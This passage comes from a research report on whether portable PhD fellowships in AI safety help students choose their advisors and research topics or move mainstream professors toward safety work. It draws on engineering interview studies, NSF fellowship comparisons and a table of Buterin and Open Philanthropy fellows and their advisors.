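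These are real gains in independence, though smaller than a change of research field. Some advisors also kept control over students they didn't pay. One student's funder offered programs at other laboratories, but she hadn't applied because her advisor didn't allow students to leave for a few months. Presumably she could have insisted, but that would have strained the relationship. An advisor who doesn't pay a student still writes recommendation letters and judges the thesis.

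Jenny's experience was much worse. She had a multi-year external fellowship, and she said her advisors reasoned that they didn't have to tell her what to do because they didn't have to pay for her. She worked on several projects that she later discarded, and felt she had "burned" her time on the fellowship. A co-advisor began helping her in her fourth year. External fellowships in the study tended to last three or four years, so her funding may have been nearly gone by then.

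The same change in incentives can explain both Melissa's freedom and Jenny's neglect. An advisor who isn't paying a student has less reason to object to what the student does, and also less reason to care whether it works. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* (Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues, 2020) describes how professors have more reason to train and manage research assistants than students on external fellowships, because a research assistant's work contributes directly to the professor's own output.

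Other students also missed the structure that a grant provides. Keysha thought her progress had suffered because no sponsor was expecting results. Priya worked on a grant-funded project while holding a fellowship, and was glad of it because the grant kept an advisor she called "scatterbrained" accountable. Her arrangement was a compromise, in that she had her own money but her advisor had to give the project his attention because he had promised to deliver it.

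Malik had an external fellowship and designed his own dissertation project. His advisor welcomed the idea and met with him every week to help him develop it. Malik's and Jenny's fellowships formally gave them similar freedom, but they received different amounts of guidance, which neither fellowship paid for.

Even students who were free to choose their own projects often stayed close to what their advisors wanted. Hannah liked knowing she could follow "some weird research path" but said she rarely departed from her advisor's plan. Jamal used his freedom to choose among projects his advisor had proposed. Sophia valued not having to do the small side projects her advisor had promised to funders. Of the students whose project choices the researchers describe in detail, Malik is closest to the independent researcher that advocates of portable funding have in mind.

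### Awards that arrive late

The effect of an award depended heavily on when the student received it. Students who won a multi-year external award in their second year or later mostly carried on with the same projects. Allison said she did the same things however she was funded. Emma said her fellowship made no difference to which projects she chose or how they developed. According to the researchers, later winners didn't gain the freedom over project and advisor that early winners described, although they valued other benefits, such as higher pay.

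The researchers attribute this to working habits and expectations that were already in place by then and hard to renegotiate. Changing course late also means abandoning unfinished work, and portable funding doesn't reduce that loss.

Another possible explanation is that a student who applies for a fellowship after joining a research group will often propose the project they are already working on, and may be happy with it. Emma and Allison did not complain that they had wanted to change direction and couldn't. Their accounts show that late money did not lead them to change direction, but are weaker evidence that it couldn't have helped a student who wanted to.

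This matters for the Buterin fellowship, which was also open to existing PhD students. A student who applied in order to switch topics had already decided to accept some of the difficulty of switching. Late awards to such students may well have a larger effect than the engineering interviews suggest. Still, a funder is much more likely to influence the choice of advisor if the student hasn't yet chosen one.

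University fellowships gave students less freedom than external ones. They usually lasted only one or two years, and students were often unsure whether they could take the money to another advisor. Some felt that even asking might offend a professor who controlled their future. The researchers thought that much of the benefit in these cases went to the advisor, who saved money while the relationship stayed the same. Avery's advisor believed the fellowship was partly his. A funder should therefore tell fellows plainly that the award is portable, preferably in a letter they can show to others.

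These findings all come from interviews with 23 students at one university before the pandemic. The students had volunteered and had stayed in their programs. Nineteen were women, although most students in their fields are men. The interviews didn't include fellows who had dropped out, so they may understate how badly things can go.

### NSF fellows and the applicants who just missed out

Funders choose people who were likely to do well anyway, so comparing fellows with ordinary PhD students would be misleading. A better comparison group is the applicants NSF considers nearly as good as its winners, who receive an honorable mention but no money. NSF publishes both lists, and *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) uses them to compare 1,836 fellows with 1,842 honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005. NSF's reviewers had placed both groups in about the top fifth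 of applicants.

In the first of two matching rounds, the researchers looked for up to two honorable mentions for each fellow, with the same gender, type of undergraduate college, graduate university and field, and roughly the same award year. For example, they would match a fellow in Stanford's chemistry department with an honorable mention in that department. They then collected each student's dissertation record, advisor, first job and publications.

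In the next round, they sorted students into groups that shared characteristics including field, application year, whether the student had already published, and the advisor's gender. They kept only groups that contained both fellows and honorable mentions. This method, called coarsened exact matching, avoids comparing a fellow with someone from a very different background.

For degrees and first jobs, they estimated the difference between the two groups, controlling for features of the student, department and university. For publications, they followed each student from five years before the award to ten years after it, and tested whether fellows' records improved more than their matches' records. The table gives the main results in percentage points. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

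| Outcome | Estimated effect of the award | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the PhD | +2.5 | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| First job was a postdoctoral position | +5.7 | 2.2 to 9.2 |
| First job was in academic research | +4.3 | 0.6 to 8.0 |
| First job was in any kind of research | −1.2 | −3.7 to 1.3 |
| Published with the advisor | +4.2 | 2.0 to 6.4 |
| Share of papers written with the advisor | +0.3 | −6.0 to 6.6 |

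The effect on completion is modest, partly because most of these students finish anyway. About 87% of the fellows completed a PhD, compared with 82% of the honorable mentions, and the controls account for roughly half of that gap.

The finding most relevant to Jenny's problem is that fellows were more likely to write papers with their advisors. If fellows typically drifted away from professors who weren't paying them, they should have been less likely to do so. Graddy-Reed and colleagues conclude that the award doesn't disrupt the apprenticeship between student and advisor, at least by this measure.

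However, fellows published more in general, so their higher chance of publishing with an advisor doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. A student with more papers has more chances to write at least one with the advisor. That would explain why the share of papers written with the advisor did not detectably change. The estimated change in that share is also imprecise. The data are compatible with a drop of six percentage points, which would be a noticeable move toward independence, and with a rise of about the same size.

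Authorship customs also make it harder to interpret whether a student published with their advisor. In the life sciences, 78% of the students did, compared with 34% in psychology and the social sciences. A professor who runs a laboratory may be listed as an author on nearly every paper it produces, including papers by students the professor seldom meets. Jenny could have counted as a success on this measure if one of her projects had worked out.

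Graddy-Reed and colleagues also compared fellows with honorable mentions among 885 students whose advisors had supervised both. The award raised the chance of publishing with the advisor by 7.4 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on the number of joint papers or their share of the student's output. This comparison rules out the possibility that fellows published more with their advisors only because they had picked professors who publish with all their students. But it may introduce a different bias, because many students choose an advisor after winning the award. A professor might accept a fellow more readily and take an honorable mention only if the student is an excellent fit, so the two groups would differ from the start.

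### What the NSF comparison leaves out

The matching makes the two groups comparable by removing differences in where students enrolled, but those differences matter a great deal here. Suppose a fellowship lets a student turn down a department where nobody shares her interests and go to Stanford instead. Graddy-Reed and colleagues would compare her with an honorable mention who also went to Stanford. Because their estimates compare students within the same department and field, they don't measure whether the award helped anyone get there. The comparison within advisors likewise doesn't measure whether the fellowship changed which advisor a student had.

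The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the prestige. A professor may spend more time on a student who has won a well-known honor like an NSF fellowship. An honorable mention carries some prestige too, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The public lists also don't include reviewers' scores. If the reviewers saw something in the winners' essays or reference letters that predicts success, matching students on gender, college and department would not account for it.

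The researchers also did not know exactly how each student with an honorable mention was funded. They assumed, with some support from a survey, that these students held research or teaching assistantships. Some may have had university fellowships instead, in which case the two groups differed less in freedom than the researchers assumed.

Among the 184 students in the top 10% of publishers in their division, the award did not increase the number of publications. This does not show that safety funders, who choose very selectively, would make no difference to the strongest students, because the researchers defined the group by how much students had published by the end of the period, including the years after the award. Fellows were more likely to end up in the group, at 12% compared with 7% of honorable mentions. Some may have got there because of the fellowship, and comparing them with honorable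 mentions who published just as much would hide that benefit.

### Do fellows learn less than research assistants?

Research assistants are paid to do research for an experienced professor, so they might be better trained than students on fellowships. *STEM doctoral students' skill development* (Grote, Patrick and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 719 students at highly ranked US universities, including 116 whose main funding was an external fellowship. Students rated how strongly they agreed that their funding had helped them learn skills in four areas: research, teamwork and project management, communication, and training and mentoring peers. In each area, external fellows were less likely than research assistants to agree strongly.

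After adjusting for field, year of study and other characteristics, a fellow's odds of agreeing that their funding had built their research skills were 0.58 times those of a research assistant. If 60% of research assistants agreed, about 47% of similar fellows would. The gap was widest for training and mentoring peers, with an odds ratio of 0.31. The gaps grow with a further control for how well students thought their funding fitted their career goals, but that control is questionable because the measure of fit included whether the funding offered opportunities to develop skills.

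A bigger problem is that the survey asked students to rate what their funding source had helped them learn, not how skilled they were. A research assistant's funding source is also their job, so everything they learn on the project counts. A fellow who learned just as much from the same research group might reasonably credit the group, since the funder only sent a stipend. Some fellows may also have arrived with more research experience and had less left to learn.

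Grote and colleagues suggest that external fellows may have fewer chances to learn from others because they work independently. Yet 97% of the external fellows belonged to a research group, compared with 93% of the research assistants, so they weren't obviously isolated. They may have done a narrower range of tasks within the group, but the survey did not measure this. Grote and colleagues also cite a study from Portugal in which students with their own competitive PhD grants were more productive than students paid from research projects. Productivity is not the same as skill, but it would be surprising if fellows had learned much less about research and still published more.

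Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) found in *Training the scientific workforce* that biomedical PhD graduates who had mainly been research assistants were more likely to take research-focused jobs in the US than those who had mainly held fellowships or traineeships. Kinoshita and colleagues put the difference at 4.6 to 11 percentage points.

Students who prefer other careers may be more likely to seek out or accept fellowships, which would produce a gap even if funding had no effect. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari tried to deal with such problems using instrumental variables. This method requires something that changes how students are funded but affects the outcome only through funding, and the results are unreliable if that assumption is wrong. Their comparison also combines fellowships with traineeships, which belong to a department and give a student much less power to leave.

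The NSF results appear to conflict with the biomedical ones, since NSF fellows were more likely than honorable mentions to start out in academic research. Graddy-Reed and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the range of fields they covered and their focus on awards made early in the PhD. The conflict is smaller when more similar outcomes are compared. The NSF award had no detectable effect on whether students took research jobs when jobs inside and outside universities were counted together. The range in the table excludes a drop as large as 4.6 points, so if fellowships push biomedical students out of research, the same probably wasn't true of NSF fellows in general.

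These findings give a funder some reason to worry about training, especially for a fellow with a distant advisor. They are not good evidence that a student offered both should turn down the fellowship. The student could accept it and still ask to join a project with regular meetings and shared deadlines, as Priya did.

### Do fellows study different things from their advisors?

None of these studies measured whether students with portable fellowships do research that their advisors would not have chosen, which is the question that matters most to a safety funder. No published study seems to have measured how far fellows' dissertations depart from their advisors' earlier work.

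In the survey that Graddy-Reed and colleagues ran alongside their main analysis, one fellow called the award "key" to choosing their own research directions, and another said it had allowed interdisciplinary work. One advisor reported that a fellow had opened up a new direction for the lab. But a fellow whose department had not supported the proposed research described feeling isolated. Of the 114 students who answered an open question about the program, 63% gave positive answers and 7% gave negative ones. These answers show that some fellows use the freedom to choose their research, but not how many do or how far their research departs from their advisors'.

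Researchers could get a better answer by taking fellows and honorable mentions who had the same advisor and comparing the text of each dissertation with the papers the advisor had published before the student arrived. If fellowships free students to choose their topics, the fellows' dissertations should be less similar to the advisor's work than the honorable mentions' dissertations are. Graddy-Reed and colleagues had already linked students to dissertation records, advisors and publications, so much of the necessary data exists. Such a study would still miss students who used the money to find an advisor who already worked on their preferred topic, because their dissertations would resemble the advisor's papers even though the fellowship had made a large difference.

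### What carries over to machine learning

Little of this evidence is about machine learning. The interviews covered chemical, civil, electrical and mechanical engineering. Grote and colleagues grouped computer science with engineering but did not include it among the eight disciplines they set out to sample. The NSF comparison covers science and engineering, but its students won their awards between 1995 and 2005, long before the current demand for machine learning researchers.

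The finding about timing probably carries over to machine learning, since it doesn't depend on laboratory equipment or anything else specific to engineering. A machine learning student who has spent two years on an advisor's methods and half-finished papers also has a lot to lose by starting again. The finding about the ability to leave probably carries over too, because a stipend that belongs to the student works the same way in any department.

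The effect on publications may also hold in computer science. Computer scientists value conference papers at least as highly as journal articles, but the main NSF analysis counted only peer-reviewed articles. When Graddy-Reed and colleagues added conference papers, books and chapters, the fellows still had about 0.7 more publications.

The reassuring result about advisors is less certain to apply to safety fellows. NSF fellows can propose any eligible topic, and presumably most work with a professor whose research is close to it. A safety fellow in a group that does no safety research lacks that match, which nobody measured. The advisor may have less to contribute to the student's papers and less to gain from them. For such a student, Jenny's account and that of the isolated NSF fellow may be better guides than the average.

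Any part of the NSF fellowship's effect that comes from prestige may also be weaker for a safety fellowship. Professors in every field know the NSF fellowship, while a mainstream machine learning professor may never have heard of a safety funder or may be skeptical of its aims. But the safety programs' international students often have fewer other sources of funding, and Nadia's case suggests that the same stipend can matter more to them.

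The Buterin award lasts longer than NSF's, so students stay independent for longer, but their advisors also go longer without a financial reason to pay attention to them. The engineering interview study recommends that outside funders require progress reports and some structure for supervision. A report like the one Buterin fellows already send each year might have revealed Jenny's discarded projects before her fourth year if she had felt able to describe them honestly, but it would have helped only if someone at the funder was prepared to step in.

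## Did safety fellows choose advisors who already cared about safety?

Most Buterin fellows whose advisors are known went to professors who were already doing safety research, instead of bringing the subject to professors who weren't. A fellowship could cause this sorting by paying for a student to join a sympathetic professor who has no grant money for them. But students who care about safety have good reason to look for such professors anyway, and several fellows had probably found one before they won the award.

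### The Buterin fellows

In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 15 PhD fellows, six of them at Berkeley. The eight names in the 2022 class match those in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Will Jones, 2022). The seven later names come only from the institute's list, which could be missing someone who gave up an award after 2022.

Most of the advisors' names come from the institute's profiles of its fellows: *Erik Jenner*, *Johannes Treutlein*, *Alexander Pan*, *Erik Jones*, *Kayo Yin*, *Stephen Casper*, *Xin Cynthia Chen* and *Zhijing Jin*. Open Philanthropy named Usman Anwar's advisor when it announced its 2022 class. The podcast host Daniel Filan (2023) introduced Caspar Oesterheld as a student of Vincent Conitzer. Luke Bailey names his advisors on his website (*Luke Bailey*).

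The table lists a fellow as enrolled before the award if a source from that time calls them a PhD student, and as not enrolled if it calls them "incoming." "Probably" means that the only evidence is an undated profile calling them a current student. The institute seems to write these profiles at the time of the award and seldom revise them, since Jenner's profile still called him incoming years after he was due to start.

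In the last column, "yes" means that before the fellow arrived, the advisor had done or supervised safety research, or had entered the field because of it. "Probably" means the advisor was doing or supervising safety research by 2020, but the fellow's starting date is uncertain. Advisors marked "unknown" may also have met the standard for "yes."

| Fellow | Class | University | Advisor | Enrolled before the award? | Advisor in safety first? |
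|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | 2022 | Cambridge | David Krueger | Yes | Yes |
| Stephen Casper | 2022 | MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Yes | Yes |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | 2022 | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause | No | Related work |
| Erik Jenner | 2022 | Berkeley | Stuart Russell | No | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich | Bernhard Schölkopf and three others | Yes | Unknown |
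| Erik Jones | 2022 | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Probably | Probably |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | No | Yes |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | Berkeley | Stuart Russell | No | Yes |
| Yawen Duan | 2023 | Cambridge (later entry: Oxford) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer | Probably | Unknown |
| Kayo Yin | 2023 | Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein | Probably | Probably (Steinhardt) |
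| Luke Bailey | 2024 | Stanford | Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma | Unknown | Unknown |
| Angira Sharma | 2024 | Oxford | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Samyak Jain | 2025 | Berkeley | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jared Moore | 2025 | Stanford | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 11 fellows with a known advisor, five had one who was clearly involved in safety first, and another two probably did.

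Russell's and Hadfield-Menell's interest in safety is the easiest to date. As a Berkeley PhD student, Hadfield-Menell worked on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and Russell was one of his three advisors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. He then became a professor at MIT and began advising Casper. About two years before Pan arrived, Steinhardt was co-advising Dan Hendrycks on what Open Philanthropy described in May 2020 as the components of safe AI. Krueger writes in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he went into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, especially existential risk.

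Conitzer is harder to classify. In the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, he explains his concern that AI systems pursuing separate goals could produce worse outcomes for everyone. This is close to Oesterheld's research, but Conitzer may have written it after Oesterheld became his student.

Whether Krause already cared about safety depends on how broadly one defines it. According to Open Philanthropy, by 2018 he was working with Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots to learn without violating physical limits. Chen's topic, safe reinforcement learning, follows naturally from that work. But preventing a robot from damaging itself is different from preventing an existential catastrophe, so Chen may have brought a new motive to a subject her advisor already knew.

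The Future of Life Institute also publishes a list of more than 60 faculty members interested in existential safety, the *AI Existential Safety Community*, and tells fellowship applicants to use it to find a mentor. Eight of the 11 fellows (all but Bailey, Chen and Jin) have an advisor on the 2026 version. But being on the list in 2026 is poor evidence of a professor's earlier views. The institute invites professors to join if they want "free funding for grad students or postdocs," so some may have signed up because a student with a fellowship asked them to.

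### Whose choices could the award have influenced?

An award can only influence where someone studies if they win it, or at least expect to, before they choose. Four fellows had clearly not yet started their PhDs when they won: Chen, Jenner, Pan and Treutlein. Jenner, Pan and Treutlein each joined an established safety researcher, and Chen joined a professor with related work.

One would expect this if the money had helped students reach sympathetic advisors. But four students are very few, and at least one had another reason for his choice. Jenner had already worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley on reward learning, in which an AI system learns what people want, so he presumably knew some of the people there before he applied.

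The 2022 winners may also have heard too late for the money to affect where they enrolled. Applicants to US PhD programs customarily have until April 15 to answer offers. Open Philanthropy dates the awards it shared with the institute to April 2022, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship* (2022) dates Jin's to May 4. The fellows probably heard privately before the public announcements, but if Jenner, Pan and Treutlein had already accepted Berkeley's offer by then, the money did not affect their choice of university. The chance of winning could still have encouraged them to apply there.

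Bailey could be a fifth case. On his website, he described himself as a first-year Stanford student supported by a Buterin fellowship and a Stanford Graduate Fellowship. If Stanford offered its own fellowship with admission, he could have gone there without the Buterin money. The Buterin fellowship might still have helped him later, because he could take it elsewhere.

All four have a safety advisor, but Anwar and Casper were already PhD students, and Jones and Yin probably were. Casper was speaking publicly as a PhD student in November 2021, just over a week after applications closed for the first Buterin round. If these students were already working with their current advisors, the award didn't lead them to those advisors.

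For these fellows, the award more plausibly helped them keep a choice they had already made. Without it, some might have needed an assistantship on another topic, perhaps with the same professor. Avoiding that would be a real benefit, but recording the advisor's name would not reveal it.

Duan's record is less helpful than it first appeared, because his change of university seems more likely to reflect a delayed start or a second award than a transfer partway through a PhD. The new entry, the Future of Life Institute's *Yawen Duan*, lists a Cambridge master's degree and research jobs at two AI safety organizations, but no earlier PhD.

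### The Open Philanthropy fellows

Open Philanthropy described 41 fellows across its five classes. The next table excludes the five who also held a Buterin award and covers the other 36. The last column counts fellows with at least one advisor on the institute's 2026 faculty list. This is a crude measure of a professor's interest in safety, but it can be applied to both programs.

| Class | Fellows | About to start a PhD | Advisor named | Advisor on the 2026 list |
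|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2022, without the shared fellows | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 29 | 6 |

Open Philanthropy gave the size of the 2021 class as four but described five people, all of whom the table includes.

Only three of the 36 fellows were about to start a PhD: Michael Janner in 2018, Siddharth Karamcheti in 2019 and Collin Burns in 2021. Open Philanthropy's announcements don't name an advisor for any of them. The other 33, including all six with an advisor on the list, had already chosen a university. The announcements therefore contain no example of the fellowship leading a student to an advisor sympathetic to safety. They describe each fellow only at the time of the award, so they also don't show whether any changed advisor later.

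Many of these fellows weren't looking for a safety advisor. Catherine, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program, wrote in an online discussion that its PhD fellows were mostly not early-career AI safety researchers. Another participant replied that the reason for funding them must then be quite different.

Catherine's description fits the first class well. Only one of the seven entries in 2018, Berkenkamp's, mentions safety. Noam Brown, for example, was building AI systems that could beat people at poker, so Tuomas Sandholm was a sensible choice of advisor whether or not Sandholm had any interest in AI safety. By 2022, eight of the 11 entries mentioned keeping AI safe or aligning it with people's values, preferences or reasoning, so her comment may not hold for the last class.

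### Why the two programs should not be pooled

Judging by the 2026 faculty list, eight of 11 Buterin fellows with known advisors had a safety-minded one (73%), compared with six of 29 Open Philanthropy fellows (21%). Combining the programs would give a larger sample, but the resulting figure, 14 of 40 (35%), would be misleading. A reader might conclude that safety students often end up with unsympathetic advisors, when most of those 40 fellows had not committed to safety research.

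Timing probably explains some of the difference between the programs. In Open Philanthropy's 2022 class, three of the five shared fellows had an advisor on the list, as did two of the five others whose advisors it named. This gap is much smaller, but five people per group is too few to conclude much.

Berkeley's large share of the fellows is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ten of Open Philanthropy's other 36 fellows were at Berkeley, including several who did not describe their research as safety. If each of the 15 Buterin fellows had the same 10-in-36 chance of being there, six or more would be at Berkeley about one time in five. Berkeley attracts many strong AI students, so any fellowship in the field would go to some of them.

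### Other explanations for the pattern

The confirmation rule accounts for part of the pattern among Buterin fellows because it screens out unsympathetic advisors. But a professor with no background in safety could also confirm support, so the rule does not explain why so many fellows work with established safety researchers.

Selection could explain some of the rest. In 2022, an outside panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher from almost 100 applications. An applicant who has worked in a well-known safety group may have more relevant papers and better-informed references, and is more likely to know which professors to approach. Of the 11 fellows with known advisors, four (Bailey, Casper, Chen and Jenner) had previously worked with CHAI. To tell whether the panel favored such applicants, we would need to know how many of the unsuccessful ones had similar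 experience.

The institute's advice to applicants may have mattered too. In their call for the second round, Chen and Jin (2022) again offered short-listed applicants the session on suitable research groups. If such a session persuaded a student to apply to Steinhardt or Russell, the program would deserve credit for its advice rather than its stipend, and advice costs a funder far less than five years of tuition and living expenses.

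Finally, students with the same interests went to the same places without either award. Rachel Freedman said in 2021 that she had wanted to get into a top US program such as Berkeley or Stanford because she knew people there were doing safety-relevant research. She joined CHAI at Berkeley, where many of the fellows also went, as a PhD student. Neither fellowship program lists her as a fellow, though she may have had other funding.

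Freedman also said that Berkeley's computer science department was poorly funded for its number of students, and that at one point it didn't have enough desks. She hadn't thought about this when applying, and doubted it would have changed her decision. This suggests that she cared more about the research than about the department's money. It doesn't show that a stipend would be irrelevant, because having no salary is different from a shortage of desks.

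She thought that since she applied, more professors had become interested in safety, and it had become more acceptable to do safety research in groups that didn't specialize in it. She was no longer sure that a student would need to aim for the top few departments. If she was right, later fellows could have found a sympathetic advisor more easily even without the fellowship, so a rise in good matches would not show that the fellowships were working.

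Casper took part in the same 2021 discussion, months before the institute announced his award. He warned that students could put too much weight on finding an advisor who works explicitly on safety, compared with finding a good one. His own advisor is a safety researcher, but some of the fellows in the table may have chosen a professor who supervises well, or chosen a group for the other people in it.

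Fellows' own accounts of how they chose their advisors would be better evidence than a list of names. But in the introduction to his website, Pan writes only that he is fortunate to have Steinhardt as an advisor and grateful for the fellowship. Bailey thanks his advisors and funders in much the same way. Neither says there whether he would have gone elsewhere without the money. Chen and Jin strongly recommend the fellowship, but they could value it highly even if it did not change where they went.

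### Comparing winners with near-misses

The best available comparison group for the fellows would be short-listed applicants who narrowly missed the award. In at least the first two rounds, both groups had access to the same advice, so they differed afterward mainly in money and prestige. Researchers could record where applicants just above and just below the cutoff enrolled and who advised them.

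To measure the effect on advisor choice, researchers should include only applicants who did not yet have an advisor. They should also count everyone offered the award, including those who lost it because no advisor would confirm support. Leaving those students out would again limit the results to students whose advisors confirmed support. The researchers would also have to check what each professor had worked on before the student arrived, because a professor who supervises a safety student for five years will probably have published some safety research by the end.

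If the winners joined safety advisors more often than the near-misses did, the award probably influenced their choice. If both groups chose similar advisors, the award mostly paid for decisions the students would have made anyway. The award might still have let winners do more safety research once they arrived, so the researchers should also compare dissertation topics.

The Buterin program is so small that this comparison could detect only a very large effect. If 70% of near-misses and 90% of winners joined a safety advisor, a study would need about 60 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The program has named 15 fellows in four classes, and some of them already had advisors.

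With so few students, the funder could learn more by asking each short-listed applicant to rank their preferred universities and advisors twice before the results come out, once assuming they win the fellowship and once assuming they don't. After they enroll, it could ask which offers they received and what funding came with each. A student might report that she turned down an assistantship in a computer vision group to join a safety researcher who could not pay her. Even one well-documented case would show that portable funding can lead a student to choose an advisor who already works on safety, though not how often this happens.

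The institute presumably still has the short lists from earlier rounds. While it reconsiders the program, it could ask past applicants, including those who didn't win, about their offers.

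## Have fellows moved mainstream advisors toward safety?

No public record clearly shows a safety fellow turning a mainstream advisor toward safety research. Many fellows had little chance to do so, because they joined professors who already worked on it. The best-documented possible case involves a student with a different fellowship, and his advisor's later actions have several other explanations.

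### What would count as steering

Suppose a fellow and her advisor publish a paper on detecting deception in language models. The advisor has allowed a student to spend a year on the subject and has probably read a few drafts, but we still don't know what the advisor would choose to work on without her.

Safety work that doesn't involve the fellow is better evidence that the fellow steered the advisor toward safety. The advisor might put a second student on a safety project, apply for a safety grant, or keep publishing on the subject after the fellow has left. Even then, the advisor may have changed direction for other reasons, so a convincing case would also include the advisor's own explanation, ideally from around the time of the change.

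### Why a student might interest a professor

Some funders would rather pay supervisors and let them pick the students. Supporters of safety scholarships reply that an interested PhD student is one of the best ways to get a professor interested in a new topic. They give no examples, but the claim is plausible.

Busy professors learn about much new research from their students. A fellow can read the safety literature, explain it in weekly meetings and run the first experiments at little cost to the professor. If a leading conference accepts the resulting paper, the professor learns that reviewers will take the subject seriously. Outside money helps because the professor doesn't have to justify a failed project to a grant agency. One NSF fellow surveyed by Graddy-Reed and colleagues said the award had made "higher-risk higher-reward research" possible.

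In the same survey, the advisor who reported a new direction for the lab called the student's award "a hugely productive opportunity to branch out my research." This is direct testimony that a fellowship can affect an advisor's own research, but it comes from one person and doesn't show who chose the direction. The advisor may have wanted to try it for years and finally had a student whose funding wasn't tied to another project. In that case, the money mattered more than the student's interests. The comment also doesn't show whether the lab kept the new direction after the student left.

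### Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt

Four student-professor pairs might be cases of a student steering a professor toward safety, but only one has enough of a public record to examine. Sam Bowman took up safety research at New York University, where Ethan Perez was a PhD student, but Bowman wasn't Perez's advisor. Zhijing Jin now has her own lab, and the safety papers that the Future of Life Institute lists under the lab's name are evidence of her later work rather than her former advisors'. For Xin Cynthia Chen, the institute lists one paper, on the limits of training AI systems with human feedback, but she wrote it with other fellows and it gives no evidence about the later research of her advisor, Andreas Krause.

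The remaining pair is Jacob Steinhardt and his PhD advisor at Stanford, Percy Liang. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists Steinhardt as a 2012 fellow. The foundation supports PhD students in science and engineering, and its award was unrelated to AI safety. Even if Steinhardt did steer Liang toward safety, he would have done so as a safety-minded student with outside funding, several years before the first safety fellowship.

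Steinhardt was thinking about AI risk before he started graduate school. In Imbue's interview *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he recalls believing in 2011 that AI would have a huge impact within 50 or 100 years, and reading arguments that it could be very dangerous. He chose graduate school in machine learning partly for that reason. But he chose his first research topic partly because he already had ideas about it, and it was how a system should reason when it has too little computing power to consider every possibility.

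He then tried to work out how to formally specify what an AI system should do, but made little progress. He moved on to robustness, which concerns whether a model still works when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone tampers with them. Even with outside money and an early interest in AI risk, he took some time to reach the subject.

Before Steinhardt arrived, Liang worked mainly on getting computers to understand language. By September 2016, he also had a safety project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reports that the Future of Life Institute had recommended $255,160 for Liang's research on building systems that cope with changed conditions and detect their own failures. This research overlapped closely with Steinhardt's interests, but we can't tell from this who influenced whom.

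Two of the project's papers illustrate the difference between permission and steering. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), by Steinhardt and Liang, showed how to estimate a model's error rate on new data without knowing the correct answers, under certain assumptions about the data's structure. Because Steinhardt was an author, the paper shows only that Liang permitted such work. The other paper, by Fereshte Khani and colleagues, described a language system that either answers correctly or declines to answer, again under certain assumptions. It is the better sign that Liang's own research was changing, because Steinhardt was not an author.

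Liang's safety work then grew. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a grant of $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students. He planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the grant's agenda, which included defending models against attack and detecting when their outputs are unreliable. The grant ran until July 2021, after Steinhardt had left Stanford. Open Philanthropy later gave another $1.5 million over three years for safety and alignment research led by Liang.

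Liang's work therefore passes the first test for steering, since he continued safety research without Steinhardt. The evidence that Steinhardt was the cause is much weaker. In the published highlights of Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford*, Liang explains that he studied robustness because systems that did very well on benchmarks failed in real use, and that he then moved toward understanding large language models because of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He doesn't mention any student, but this is only weak evidence against steering, because a professor describing his research in a short interview will usually discuss ideas before who suggested them.

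The answer also depends on what counts as safety research. Liang's 2016 project used self-driving cars as a main example. The institute behind the Buterin fellowship funded that project as AI safety, but the fellowship's current rules would not automatically count work on preventing car accidents. Under a narrow definition, Liang may have moved into safety later than 2016, or moved less far toward it.

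Steinhardt's influence on later students is easier to see. He became a professor at Berkeley, where Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to help run his lab, and he advised three Buterin fellows. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists papers he wrote with two of them, Alexander Pan and Erik Jones. When a funded student becomes a professor, the field gains a sympathetic advisor without anyone having to persuade an existing one. The same list includes a 2025 paper by Steinhardt, Liang and others on getting language models to reveal unwanted behavior. The two evidently still share research interests, but this paper can't show what Liang would study without him.

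### Other reasons for an advisor to change

Liang could have moved toward safety without Steinhardt because the subject was becoming respectable in machine learning. Kumar reports that in 2016 Liang thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around reliable machine learning. By 2025, Open Philanthropy could point to many researchers who had switched into safety over the previous few years. Some of them presumably never supervised a fellow. When a field is moving toward safety, a professor who supervises a fellow is likely to move too, and people may credit the fellow rather than the trend.

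Language models also changed what was worth studying. Liang recalls in Stanford University's *Podcast episode* that he had been a skeptic, and he says in his interview with Imbue that GPT-3 did far more than he had imagined a language model could. The notes to Steinhardt's interview list GPT-3 among the work that influenced him most. If GPT-3 impressed both, their research could have moved in a similar direction without either persuading the other.

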